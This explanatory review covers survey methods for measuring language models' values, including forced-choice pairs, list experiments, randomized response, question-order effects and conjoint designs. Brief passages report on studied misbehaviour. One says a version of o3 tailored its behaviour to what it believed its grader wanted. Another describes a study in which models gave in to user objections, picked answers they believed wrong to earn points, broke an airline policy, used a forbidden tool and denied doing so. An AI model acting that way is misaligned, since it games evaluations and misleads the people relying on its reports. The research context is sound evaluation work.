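In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested ways to reduce socially desirable answers from three models playing 5,441 American survey participants. Neither a preamble encouraging sincerity nor a request for analytical reasoning systematically improved the answers. Wording the questions more neutrally and asking what "this respondent" would think brought two of the models' answers closer to human ones, but most of these improvements were too uneven across the ten questions to generalise. Third-person phrasing alone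 more reliably reduced the excess of desirable answers in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini.

Chapala and colleagues could measure success because they had the human answers. They also found that the desirable option was the more left-leaning one on every question that had a desirable direction, so a model may favour it for political reasons rather than to look good. Third-person phrasing also has a drawback for measuring a model's own values, because a model answering "What would this respondent think?" is predicting someone else's view and may do so well without sharing it.

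### Pairing statements that look equally good

A researcher can have respondents choose which of two equally flattering statements describes them better, instead of asking them to be honest. This format, called desirability-matched forced choice, removes the opportunity to look good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built such a questionnaire for the Big Five and compared it with ordinary ratings.

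They first had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 personality statements from 1 to 9. To check these ratings, they also had the models rate 100 personality adjectives that people had already rated, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.95. They then used a computer search to choose 30 pairs of statements about different traits with nearly equal desirability. The largest difference within a pair was 0.18. One pair was "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00, and another was "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties", both rated 1.03.

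Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played the same 50 invented personas, which had known levels of the five traits. Each persona answered both questionnaires twice, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to make a really good impression. The second instruction, known as "fake-good", comes from research on how well people can fake a personality test. In the ordinary version, the models rated each of the 60 statements separately on a seven-point scale. In the paired version, they compared two statements at a time on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate".

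For each model and trait, Okada and colleagues calculated

standardised shift = average of (fake-good score − honest score) / standard deviation of those differences

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive shift always means a more desirable profile. The measure depends on both how far the personas shift and how uniformly. An average shift of 1 gives a value of 2 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but 0.5 if the standard deviation is 2. A very large value may therefore mean that a model exaggerates moderately but by a similar amount for every persona.

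### Why counting choices misleads

An obvious way to score the pairs is to give a point to the trait whose statement the respondent chooses. Suppose a questionnaire has 30 pairs covering kindness, diligence and calmness, ten for each combination of two traits, and respondents always choose the statement for the trait on which they are higher.

| Respondent | True kindness, diligence, calmness | Points |
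|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 8, 7 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Ben | 3, 2, 1 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Cleo | 3, 8, 7 | 0, 20, 10 |

Ana is far higher than Ben on every trait, but they get the same points. Ana and Cleo are equally calm, but Cleo scores 10 for calmness and Ana scores 0. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They add up to the same total for every respondent (here 30), so they describe priorities within one respondent and can't rank respondents against each other. Ipsative scores would also make the forced choice look immune to faking. A respondent who gains points on one trait must lose them on another, so the average shift across traits is zero however much the respondent fakes.

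Okada and colleagues avoided constant totals with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a respondent's traits and the properties of each statement together. Each statement has a strength a, which describes how closely it reflects its trait, and the respondent's level on that trait is θ. The statement's appeal to the respondent is aθ, or −aθ if it describes the low end of the trait. The answer to a pair depends on

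(appeal of the right statement − appeal of the left statement) / √2

Cut-off points estimated for each pair turn this number into one of the seven answers. If a kindness statement and a diligence statement both have a strength of 1, the difference in appeal is 1 for both Ana (9 − 8) and Ben (3 − 2), so we can't distinguish Ana from Ben using this pair. With strengths of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 9.5 for Ana and 3.5 for Ben. Pairs with unequal strengths therefore provide some information about overall levels.

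### What the nine models did

With ordinary ratings, instructions to fake good made the profile significantly more desirable in all 45 combinations of nine models and five traits. The shifts were roughly as large as those in studies of people told to fake. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant, and the shifts generally shrank most for the models that had shifted most with ordinary ratings.

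The other 41 shifts were not necessarily negligible, because with 50 personas and a correction for multiple comparisons, a standardised shift has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. Okada and colleagues treat anything above 0.2 as a reason for caution, and they report that some models kept a noticeable shift.

Under honest instructions, matched pairs often recovered the assigned personalities less well than ordinary ratings did, although the correlation between estimated and assigned traits was still 0.5 or above for most models. The paired questionnaire collected only 30 answers, compared with 60 for the ordinary one, which may explain part of the difference. Okada and colleagues recommend ordinary ratings when the aim is to recover a persona under honest conditions, and matched pairs when the respondent has a reason to look good.

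Some of the reduction may also come from insensitivity to faking instead of resistance to it. Every pair in the published list joins two statements that point in the desirable direction or two that point in the undesirable one, which is almost unavoidable when pairs are matched on desirability. If faking raises all five desirable traits by the same amount, the appeal of both statements in a pair changes together, and the difference between them changes only to the extent that the statements differ in strength. Such a questionnaire can therefore barely detect a uniform improvement.

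The recovery results don't settle this, because scores that contain no information about a persona's overall level can still correlate up to √(4/5), or about 0.89, with its true traits if the five traits are unrelated. The limit is lower when the desirable traits tend to go together. Pairing "Remain calm under pressure" with "Shirk my duties" would reveal the overall level much better, but any respondent who wanted to look good would know which to choose.

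### From assigned personas to a model's own values

When a model playing a persona described as lazy claims to be hard-working, researchers know the claim is false because the description fixes the persona's true attitude. A model answering for itself has no such description to check its answers against. The experiment by Okada and colleagues therefore shows how well a questionnaire recovers personalities that researchers assigned, but it does not measure the model's own values.

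The gap between scores under the two instructions is also a poor estimate of the bias in a model's ordinary answers. Suppose a model scores 4.5 on agreeableness when told to be honest and 4.9 when told to impress. If its behaviour merits 4.5, its honest answer has no bias, and the gap of 0.4 shows only that it can follow an instruction to exaggerate. If its behaviour merits 3, the honest answer is already 1.5 points too high, yet the gap is still 0.4. A model that always gives the most flattering answer has no gap, because its score can't go any higher. Okada and colleagues describe the fake-good condition as a controlled stress test, which is fair because it measures how far a score can move under pressure.

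Matched pairs can still be useful for studying a model's own values, because they require only a repeatable tendency to choose one statement over the other. The scoring is harder to transfer, because Okada and colleagues estimated the strengths of the statements from up to 900 completed questionnaires per format, and a model answering for itself is a single respondent. A researcher could reuse those estimates, but would have to assume that the statements work the same way when the model has no persona.

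Researchers can often simply report how frequently the model chooses each statement and interpret the result as an order of priorities. If a model chooses "I tell people unwelcome truths" over an equally admired statement about sparing their feelings, the choice is evidence about its priorities, though not about how virtuous it is overall. Researchers should show each pair in both orders and collect new desirability ratings for the culture and topic they are studying. Repeating the pairs with different descriptions of the user is also useful, because two statements that most people admire equally may not appeal equally to a particular user.

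## Asking indirectly: list experiments and randomized response

Matched pairs remove the flattering option, but survey researchers have also tried to make unflattering answers safe to give, by collecting answers so that nobody can tell what any one person said. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) starts from the premise that people cooperate better when their answers reveal less, even to the interviewer.

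In Warner's method, each person privately spins a spinner that points to A with probability p and to B otherwise. Group A might be people who have used illegal drugs, and group B everyone else. The person says only whether the spinner points to their own group, and never which group that is. If a share π of people belong to group A, the share y who say "yes" is

y = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

and therefore

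π = (y + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p = 0.75 and 40% of people say "yes", the estimated share who have used drugs, π, is 0.15/0.5, or 30%. A "yes" raises the probability that a respondent has used drugs from 30% to only 56%.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If half the population belongs to group A and everyone is truthful, a direct question needs about 100 people for a standard error of 5 points, while Warner's method with p = 0.75 needs about 400. A p closer to 0.5 protects people better, but at exactly 0.5 their answers contain no information about how many belong to group A.

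Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2010), in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, describe a version with two dice. People answer truthfully if they roll 5 to 10 (probability 3/4), say "yes" if they roll 2, 3 or 4 (1/6), and say "no" if they roll 11 or 12 (1/12). If y is the share of people who say "yes", the estimated share with the trait is π = (y − 1/6)/(3/4). The formula works only if people follow the instructions. If everyone ignored them and said "no", the estimate would be −22%. If nobody had the trait but a tenth of people answered at random, it would be about 4%. According to Peeters and colleagues, people who have the trait disobey because they fear that a "yes" will expose them, and people who don't have it disobey because they fear that a forced "yes" will make them look guilty.

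### Reporting a number instead of an answer

In a list experiment, the researcher randomly splits the sample into two groups. The control group gets a list of harmless statements, and the treatment group gets the same list plus one sensitive statement. People report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. If the control group averages 2.00 and the treatment group 2.35, the difference of 0.35 implies that 35% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

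This inference assumes that the added statement doesn't change people's answers to the others and that people report their counts truthfully. Suppose the sensitive statement makes a tenth of the treatment group more cautious, so that each of them rejects one harmless statement they would otherwise have accepted. The treatment mean falls to 2.25 and the estimate falls to 25%, even though just as many people agree with the sensitive statement.

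A count also stops protecting people when it includes every item on the list. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) gives the example of a Kenyan survey about an election campaign, in which the sensitive item was receiving money from a party or politician. Twelve people said that all five events on the list had happened to them, so the interviewer could tell that they had taken money. Researchers try to avoid this by mixing common and rare items.

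List experiments are also less precise than direct questions, because the harmless items add noise and only half the sample sees the sensitive one. For a sample of 2,000 people, half of whom hold the sensitive view, Blair and colleagues calculate a standard error of 1.1 points for a direct question and 4.1 for a typical list experiment. The list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. With 1,000 people, the list experiment gives the better estimate only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points, according to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*.

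### Whether people's answers become more accurate

Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases. On average, the lists gave estimates about 4 percentage points higher where researchers expected people to hide something, and about 12 points lower where they expected people to exaggerate. Estimates of vote buying were 8 points higher with lists and estimates of support for authoritarian regimes were 14 points lower, but there was no clear evidence that people hide racial or religious prejudice.

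A higher estimate of a shameful behaviour is an improvement only if the extra admissions are true. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for studies that could check each person's answer against what they had done. They found only two such studies of list experiments, and in both the list was less accurate than the direct question. Among Ugandan firms, about 18% of the reports of tax evasion were false with the list, compared with 5% with direct questions. In a study of voter turnout, people seem to have given a plausible number without working through the list.

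Randomized response did poorly in many of the settings that Bursztyn and colleagues examined, and some estimates were negative. Distrust may be part of the problem. In one set of experiments, more than 79% of participants said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous. An elaborate privacy procedure can also make the question seem dangerous. Confusion and carelessness matter too. *False Positives and the “More-is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (2021) traces false admissions in a related technique partly to people who rush and answer at random, though it finds the problem less severe for list experiments.

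### A list experiment on three models

*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a list experiment to look for views that language models do not state openly. The baseline list had two true statements, "The Earth revolves around the Sun" and "Dolphins are mammals", and two false ones, "Two plus two equals five" and "The Earth is flat". To test for a sensitive view, Chupilkin added a statement that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". As a placebo, he replaced the sensitive statement with a false one, "The Sun rises in the West".

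The prompt introduced the task as an academic survey and asked only for the number of statements the model agreed with. Each model answered the baseline list 100 times and each longer list 100 times, with the statements in random order and the temperature set to 1 where the provider allowed it. Chupilkin also asked about the same topics directly, 100 times with a yes/no question and 100 times with a scale from 0 to 100.

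| Model | List experiment | Yes/no question | Average above 50 on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement on all four topics, most on surveillance and least on discrimination | No approval on any topic | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Agreement on all four topics, most on surveillance and least on a nuclear strike | Approval of surveillance only | Surveillance |
| GPT-5 | Agreement on surveillance, close to zero on the rest | Approval of surveillance only | Surveillance |

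The placebo had no measurable effect on any model. Chupilkin concludes that direct questions hide latent approvals in Sonnet and Gemini, while GPT-5 answers much the same way however it is asked. Chupilkin warns against treating these approvals as the models' "true beliefs" and calls them evaluative tendencies that may affect what the models write in some contexts.

### What the models may have been agreeing with

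The sensitive statements are weak claims. Someone who opposes nearly all discrimination but accepts a minimum age for driving must agree that discrimination can sometimes be justified. Agreement is therefore poor evidence of approval in any ordinary sense.

The baseline statements may also have changed the task. A statement about torture that appears next to claims about dolphins and the shape of the Earth looks like another claim to mark true or false, and the word "sometimes" makes it easy to mark true. A direct question about torture may instead lead the model to state its general position, so both answers could be sincere.

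A model can answer "no" to a direct question and still show a positive list result without hiding anything. Suppose its agreement with a statement is 35 on a 100-point scale. It may say "no" every time to a yes/no question, give 35 on the scale, and include the statement in its count about a third of the time. Chupilkin found that the scale produced scores above zero for more topics than the yes/no question did, so the models expressed some of this supposedly hidden agreement openly.

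The placebo statement, that the Sun rises in the West, rules out the possibility that the models report a higher number for any longer list. But all three models can easily reject that statement. A model might count correctly when every statement is plainly true or false and still miscount when a moral statement seems partly right, an error that an obviously false placebo statement cannot detect.

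### Why a count gives a model no cover

A list experiment protects respondents because the researcher learns only the group's average and cannot work out what any one member believes. When a researcher samples one model 200 times, that model is the whole group, so the average reveals the model's own probability of agreeing, which the method is supposed to conceal.

Even a single answer to one of Chupilkin's lists would reveal a respondent's view of the sensitive statement. Anyone who knows basic science agrees with exactly two of the baseline statements, so a count of three means agreement with the sensitive statement and a count of two means disagreement. The design resembles Warner's spinner with p = 1, which always points to the same statement and so hides nothing. Mixing true and false statements keeps counts away from the ends of the list, but the statements also have to be ones that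 people disagree about.

Randomized response is even harder to set up. If the researcher's program rolls the dice and puts the result in the prompt, the researcher knows which answers were supposed to be truthful. If the model makes up its own roll, the result may not be random, and the model may reveal it in any reasoning it writes out.

The model sees only one list in each fresh conversation, so it may not notice any of this. Chupilkin's argument could also hold even if the model isn't trying to conceal anything. Developers train models not to endorse torture, and this training may affect a plain "yes" more than a number. A list would then bypass the trained response. That would be a useful finding about how far the training reaches, but it wouldn't make the count a more truthful answer than the "no".

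Blair and colleagues give four conditions for the bias these methods are meant to reduce. The respondent must have an audience in mind, believe that the audience can learn the answer, believe that it prefers a particular answer, and expect some bad consequence from giving another. Something similar is possible in a model, since the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested changed its behaviour according to what it believed its grader wanted. But a list experiment targets only the belief that the audience can learn the answer, so a researcher would need evidence that the model has this belief and that the list weakens it.

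### A control with known answers

A better control would use harmless value statements, such as "Arriving late to a party can sometimes be justified" and "A family recipe should never be changed", because sensitivity would not distort the model's direct answers to them. The researcher first asks about each statement directly, in many new conversations, to find out how often the model agrees. The set should include some statements the model almost always accepts, some it almost always rejects and some on which its answers are split. The researcher then adds each one to a baseline list in place of the sensitive statement.

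If the model counts properly, harmless statements should get about the same rate of agreement in the list as they do when asked directly. Suppose that agreement with torture is 0% when the model is asked directly and 35% in the list, while agreement with harmless statements goes from near 0% to 30%. The format alone would then account for about 30 of the 35 points. If the harmless statements stayed near 0%, miscounting would be a much less likely explanation for the torture result.

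Researchers can also check the baseline list against direct questions. The average count should equal the sum of the rates at which the model agrees with each statement separately. If the model accepts four baseline statements 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the time when asked directly, the average count should be 2.00. An average of 2.40 shows that, even without a sensitive statement, the list changed the model's judgments or the model miscounted.

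Baseline statements that divide opinion make the counts noisier. With the variances that Blair and colleagues found in human surveys, 100 answers per list would give a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and reducing it to 3 would take about 2,000 answers per list. Pollsters could rarely afford that many answers from people, but collecting them from a model is affordable.

### Whether the counts predict behaviour

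Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, checked list answers against what models did, as the tax study did for firms. They tested six small and medium-sized models on four kinds of misbehaviour: abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points, breaking an airline's policy, and using a forbidden tool under pressure. They measured how often each model misbehaved under different conditions, such as different school subjects. They also used list experiments, with 100 runs per condition, to estimate how often the model would say it misbehaves in that condition.

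The correlation between the list estimates and the measured rates was 0.00 (95% interval −0.09 to +0.10). The lists did not show where a model was more likely to misbehave, even though they used about half of the model calls the study made for predictions.

The models also kept up their denials when they were promised anonymity. Only one model's randomized responses predicted how readily it gave in to objections, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation arose because the model chose the deniable answer more often in some conditions than in others, which Blandfort and Pawar do not regard as honest disclosure. They also needed other data to tell whether more hedging meant more misbehaviour or less.

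These results concern predictions of behaviour, so they do not directly refute Chupilkin's findings about moral statements. A model may also be unable to predict its own behaviour, in which case the privacy of a list experiment could not have helped it give an accurate answer.

### A gap without a secret

Unlike balanced keying and counterbalancing, list experiments and randomized response can uncover hidden views only if respondents have an attitude before the question is asked and a motive to conceal it. Blair and colleagues say that their account assumes each respondent has one true value and fails for people who have no specific attitude. A model that constructs its answer from the prompt may answer a list and a direct question differently without concealing anything.

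If the assumptions fail, they add, the difference between the two results shows only how much the answer depends on the method. That can still be worth knowing. Chupilkin suggests using list experiments to test whether a model's judgments stay the same across formats, which doesn't require assuming that the model has a secret belief. To call the list result the model's real view, a researcher would also have to show that the view persists across other wordings and that the model's direct answer changes when it has less reason to hide that view.

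## Testing whether earlier questions change later answers

An earlier question, like a change of format, can alter an answer even when nobody is hiding anything. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half answered about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, report that 50% trusted Clinton when his question came first and 57% when it came second. Trust in Gore fell from 68% when his question came first to 60% when it came second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each was asked about first, but 3 points when each was asked about second.

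In an assimilation effect, the answers to two questions move closer together when one follows the other, while in a contrast effect they move apart. Gallup found a contrast effect in 1995 when it asked about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, two Republican leaders. Among people who said yes or no, Gingrich's rating fell from 48% when he was asked about first to 41% when he was asked about second, while Dole's rose from 69% to 71%.

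Both ratings can also move in the same direction. In a 1996 poll on racial hostility, the share of people who said that many or almost all white people dislike black people rose from 42% when that question came first to 54% when it came second. The share who said the same about black people disliking white people rose from 46% to 56%. Sometimes the order affects only one of the two questions. Pew Research Center found in 2003 that 45% of people supported legal agreements for same-sex couples when asked after a question about same-sex marriage, compared with 37% without that question, while answers about marriage hardly depended on the order. Researchers therefore can't predict an order effect from the order alone and have to check each question separately.

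### What a random order can remove

The usual remedy is to randomly assign people to different question orders. Pew points out that this spreads the influence of earlier questions evenly over the items but does not eliminate it. In the Gallup poll, averaging the two halves gives Clinton 53.5%, which is neither his rating when he was asked about first nor his rating after a question about Gore.

Averaging across question orders removes less bias than averaging across the order of options within an item. With two questions, the one about Gore can influence Clinton's rating only when it comes first. The other order has no opposite influence to cancel this effect, so averaging only halves it.

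Researchers can still measure the effect through random assignment, by comparing people who got a question early with people who got it late. This takes a large sample. With about 500 people in each half, the 7-point change in Clinton's rating has a standard error of about 3 points. Other items can't influence the answers of people who got a question first, but when 36 items are in random order, only one person in 36 gets a given item first.

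Pollsters who track opinion over time often keep the question order fixed instead. Every wave then has much the same bias, so a change between waves is more likely to be real, although the measured level of opinion may still be wrong.

### Fresh conversations or one conversation

Researchers can ask a language model each item in a fresh conversation, which removes order effects between items. This only requires the model to have a repeatable tendency, not a fixed attitude.

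The main drawback of asking one question per prompt is that it uses more tokens, because any shared material must be repeated for each question. *SCBO* (2026), a proposal for grouping related survey questions, describes one question per prompt as the prevailing practice in simulations of human respondents. On the World Values Survey, the shared material in each prompt, such as the description of the person, averaged 491 tokens, compared with 71 for the question itself. If ten questions shared that material, the prompt would need about 120 tokens per question instead of 562. A researcher who measures a model's own values has no person to describe, so grouping questions would save much less.

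The alternative is to keep the items and the model's answers in one conversation. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, argue for this because people use chatbots in conversations, where earlier turns affect later replies. They gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire, once with each item on its own and once with the earlier items and answers included.

Models were generally more consistent when the items were asked in a conversation. When Sandhan and colleagues varied the wording of the answer options, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same score in all three runs on 12% of the items when asked in isolation and 70% when asked in conversation. This is weak evidence of a more stable personality, because a model can become consistent by repeating its earlier answers. A model that answered "moderately accurate" to the first item in every run, then repeated it for the other 119,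 would get the same scores each time.

The conversation also changed the personality scores, most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Yet reordering the questions had little effect on these two models, although it did affect Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher who only shuffled the questions within a conversation would have missed the large shift in the GPT models. To detect it, the researcher also needs to compare the answers with those from fresh conversations.

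A test that asks several questions in one conversation also needs a control for ordinary variation between runs. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a model played Korean survey participants who each answered 36 items in a single request. Up to 32% of the personas changed their answer to an item when the items were in random order. But up to 14% did so between runs with the same order, so attributing the whole 32% to order would overstate its effect.

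The choice between fresh and shared conversations depends on how the result will be used. Fresh conversations suit an assistant that answers single questions, and they make models easier to compare because every model gets the same context. For an assistant that advises people over many turns, a researcher should also test its answers later in a conversation. A run of 119 personality items is a poor imitation of such a conversation. A more realistic test would put the value question after an ordinary exchange, such as one about a sick parent's care, and vary what the user and the assistant said in it.

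### A regularity in how people's answers differ

Order effects in people follow a surprising pattern. The table shows all four combinations of answers in the Clinton–Gore poll, among people who said yes or no to both questions. (Its totals therefore differ from the percentages for the whole sample.)

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.47% | 2.55% |
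| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |
| **Two different answers** | **22.14%** | **22.46%** |

More people trusted both men when Gore came first, and fewer trusted neither. These two differences nearly cancel, so the chance that a person gave two different answers was almost the same in both orders, 0.221 and 0.225. Wang and Busemeyer call this the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". For any two yes/no questions A and B, let

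q = [P(yes to A, then no to B) + P(no to A, then yes to B)] − [P(yes to B, then no to A) + P(no to B, then yes to A)]

The first bracket comes from the group that answered A first and the second from the group that answered B first. The equality predicts that q = 0. It allows only order effects that leave the rate of differing answers unchanged.

One poll is weak evidence for the equality. With samples of this size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 3 percentage points, so a match within 0.3 points is partly luck. But in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) found that the equality held closely across 72 datasets, 70 from national surveys and two from laboratory experiments.

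The prediction comes from a theory that borrows its mathematics from quantum mechanics, where the order of two measurements can matter. In the theory, answering a question changes a person's state of belief, and that changed state affects the next answer. The theory does not claim that the brain is a quantum system. It predicts the equality only if nothing else changes the context between the questions. Gallup broke this condition in a poll about the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson by explaining before each question why that player was barred from the Hall of Fame. 34% of people answered the two questions differently in one order, and 19% did in the other.

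### The same pattern from simple repetition

A much simpler process also satisfies the equality, as Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves. Imagine that a respondent repeats the previous answer with probability r and otherwise answers as if the question had come first. If a and b are the chances of a yes to A and B in first place, then

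chance of two different answers = (1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

Exchanging a and b leaves this unchanged, so it is the same in both orders. The order still matters, because the chance of a yes to B in second place is b + r(a − b). With the poll's 50% for Clinton, 68% for Gore and r = 0.4, Clinton would get 57% in second place and Gore 61%, very close to Gallup's figures. (The formula would also have 30% of people giving two different answers instead of 22%, because it treats opinions of the two men as unrelated.)

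Repetition of this kind can't explain all the human data. It always pulls the second answer towards the first, so it can't produce the contrast between Gingrich and Dole. It also predicts that order effects grow with the gap between the ratings the two items get when each is asked about first, but Kang reports that Wang and colleagues found almost no such relation (a correlation of 0.04). In reply to Wang and colleagues, *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* discusses a wider class of repetition models that use only ordinary probability.

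In *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016) derived a further prediction from the simplest versions of the quantum account and found that most of the available data contradict it, which leaves only the more complicated versions. Satisfying the QQ equality therefore does not show how a person or a language model arrives at an answer.

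### A pilot on one small model

Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from historical polls, three were copies with the names changed, and five were new.

1. Put the first question to the model and read the probabilities of the two answers.
2. Write each possible answer into the conversation in turn, as if the model had given it.
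3. Ask the second question after each one and read the probabilities again.
4. Combine the readings into the chances of all four pairs of answers, then repeat everything in the reverse order.

For the 13 pairs with options labelled A and B, Kang also swapped the labels and averaged the results. The technical checks all passed, but the answer probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Kang called a pair saturated if one answer had a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the pair's readings. When the model answered directly, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. When Kang told the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll, 7 of the 8 pairs with a known year were still saturated.

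When q was averaged over the two labellings, the equality held to within 0.02 for 5 pairs and failed for 13. The labels strongly affected these results. For 4 of the 13 pairs that had labels, the equality held with one labelling and failed with the other. One pair had q = −0.56 with the first labelling and +0.92 with the second, so its average of +0.18 is far from both.

### Why near-certain probabilities can't replace a spread of answers

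The 22% in the Gallup poll comes from differences between people, some of whom trusted one man and not the other. A model whose next-token probabilities are all 0 or 1 has no such variation. With one labelling, it gives a single pair of answers in each order, so the chance that the two answers differ is either 0 or 1, and q can only be −1, 0 or 1. Such a model may pass the test only because it answered no to both questions in both orders.

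A model can satisfy the equality even when question order greatly changes its answers. In one of Kang's pairs, the model had a 39% chance of saying yes to both questions and a 61% chance of saying no to both when question A came first. When B came first, it said no to both with near certainty. The order changed support for each question by 39 points, but the equality held because the two answers never differed in either order.

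An order effect can also be hard to see when the model is nearly certain of its answer. Suppose an earlier question lowers the log-odds of a yes by 2. If the model would otherwise say yes 73% of the time, the figure falls to 27%. If it would otherwise say yes 99.9% of the time, the figure falls only to 99.3%, and a researcher who samples a hundred answers will probably see no change. The shift in log-odds is the same in both cases, so researchers who have access to the probabilities should report log-odds as well.

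In the cases Kang checked, sampled answers agreed with the probabilities, and more samples would still come from a single respondent. Kang suggests mixing personas or different models to come closer to a human population, as long as researchers also report each component separately, because opposite violations can cancel in the total. Such a mixture would help simulate a poll. For measuring one model's values, near-certainty is acceptable in itself because the model may have a clear tendency, but it becomes a problem when it depends on whether "yes" is labeled A or B.

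### Wider tests of earlier answers

Kang's pilot covers one small model with reasoning switched off, so it can't show how common saturation is. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested more broadly, using 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions were short judgments about activities, foods, animals and social groups, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Are most politicians honest?" In 67% of the cases Armstrong analysed from the 19 instruction-tuned models, the model gave one answer to the second question a probability of at least 0.99 when asked that question separately. Some of these questions have fairly obvious answers, so the share may be lower for contested values.

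Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's answer to one question, then asked another question about the same thing, for 3,600 ordered pairs. The measure of influence was

coupling = log-odds of a second yes after "Yes" − log-odds of a second yes after "No"

In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer moved the probability of a second yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it moved by 71. In 15 of the 22 models, a first yes made a second yes less likely for most pairs of questions. This may reflect consistency between answers rather than a contrast effect. For example, a model that has just called chess a sport may then answer no when asked whether chess is mainly a hobby.

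The direction of the influence can depend on the system prompt. In the same Qwen3-4B model that Kang tested, the coupling was positive for 12% of pairs when the prompt described a person taking an opinion survey, and for 81% when it described a helpful assistant. An order effect measured under one prompt is a poor guide to the effect under another, even in the same model.

Armstrong also found that removing a single component of the models' internal activity, the same one for every topic, eliminated at least 83% of the coupling in every model. The influence thus seems to depend largely on a general trace of having answered yes or no. Tourangeau and Rasinski's account of how people answer gives a bigger role to the particular beliefs that an earlier question brings to mind. Armstrong's design could not detect that kind of influence, because both conditions included the earlier question and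 differed only in the answer to it. It also used answers that the model might never have given on its own. An auditor should add a condition with no earlier question and one in which the model answers the first question freely.

### What an order effect says about an attitude

People can have firm attitudes and still show large order effects. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (Blutner and beim Graben, 2014) describes a classic American example. In 1950, 36% of respondents would let Communist reporters work in the United States when that question came first, but 73% would when it followed a question about whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. In 1982 the figures were 55% and 75%. A plausible explanation is that the question about American reporters reminded people of a principle of equal treatment. Someone may firmly believe in equal treatment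 and also distrust Communists just as firmly, and the question order then affects which attitude they answer from.

The same result could also occur if people form their opinions on the spot. Zheng Wang, who worked on the QQ equality, told Inside Science that people form opinions about complex issues this way. An order effect alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, but it does show that no single percentage describes support for Communist reporters in every context.

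A lack of order effects does not prove that an attitude exists. A model that always answers B will do so whatever the previous question was. Asking each question in a fresh conversation also removes order effects, even if the model has no leaning on the topic.

For a model, it is more informative to measure how far a tendency persists across contexts. If a model supports legal euthanasia in 95% of fresh conversations, in 90% after a question about patients' autonomy and in 80% after one about pressure on the elderly, it has a tendency that context modifies. If support falls to 10% after the model has answered no to "Is chess a sport?", the 95% applies only to the opening of a conversation. Researchers should therefore include unrelated earlier questions as a control. When these change the answer as much as related ones do, the likely cause is a habit of repeating or alternating answers, and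 the change is weak evidence of which considerations affect the model's answer about euthanasia.

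## Using conjoint designs to find what a model trades off

A model may rate both honesty and kindness as important under every wording of a question without showing which it would give up for the other. Market researchers have studied such tradeoffs since the early 1970s with conjoint designs, in which respondents choose between profiles, such as job candidates or hotels, whose attributes vary at random. Because several attributes vary at once, the choices show how much each one counts when the others are also present.

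*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2013) shows what such choices can establish. In one experiment, American adults acted as immigration officials and decided five times which of two immigrants to admit. The immigrants varied in nine attributes, including education, profession and country of origin. In another, 311 people chose between presidential candidates described by eight attributes. Those attributes allow 186,624 different candidates, but the participants judged only 1,733 pairs, far too few to find out how popular each possible candidate is.

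### The average effect of one attribute

The researchers instead estimated the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in a profile's chance of winning when one attribute changes. For the effect of wealth, imagine a rich candidate facing a particular opponent. Make the candidate poor, leave everything else alone, and note how far the chance of winning changes. Then repeat this for every combination of the other attributes and every opponent, and average the changes, giving more weight to combinations that occur more often. If the attributes vary independently, the calculation is simple:

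AMCE = share of rich candidates that respondents chose − share of poor candidates that they chose

In the experiments, being Mormon rather than having no religion lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points. Having a bachelor's degree rather than no formal education raised an immigrant's chance by 18 points.

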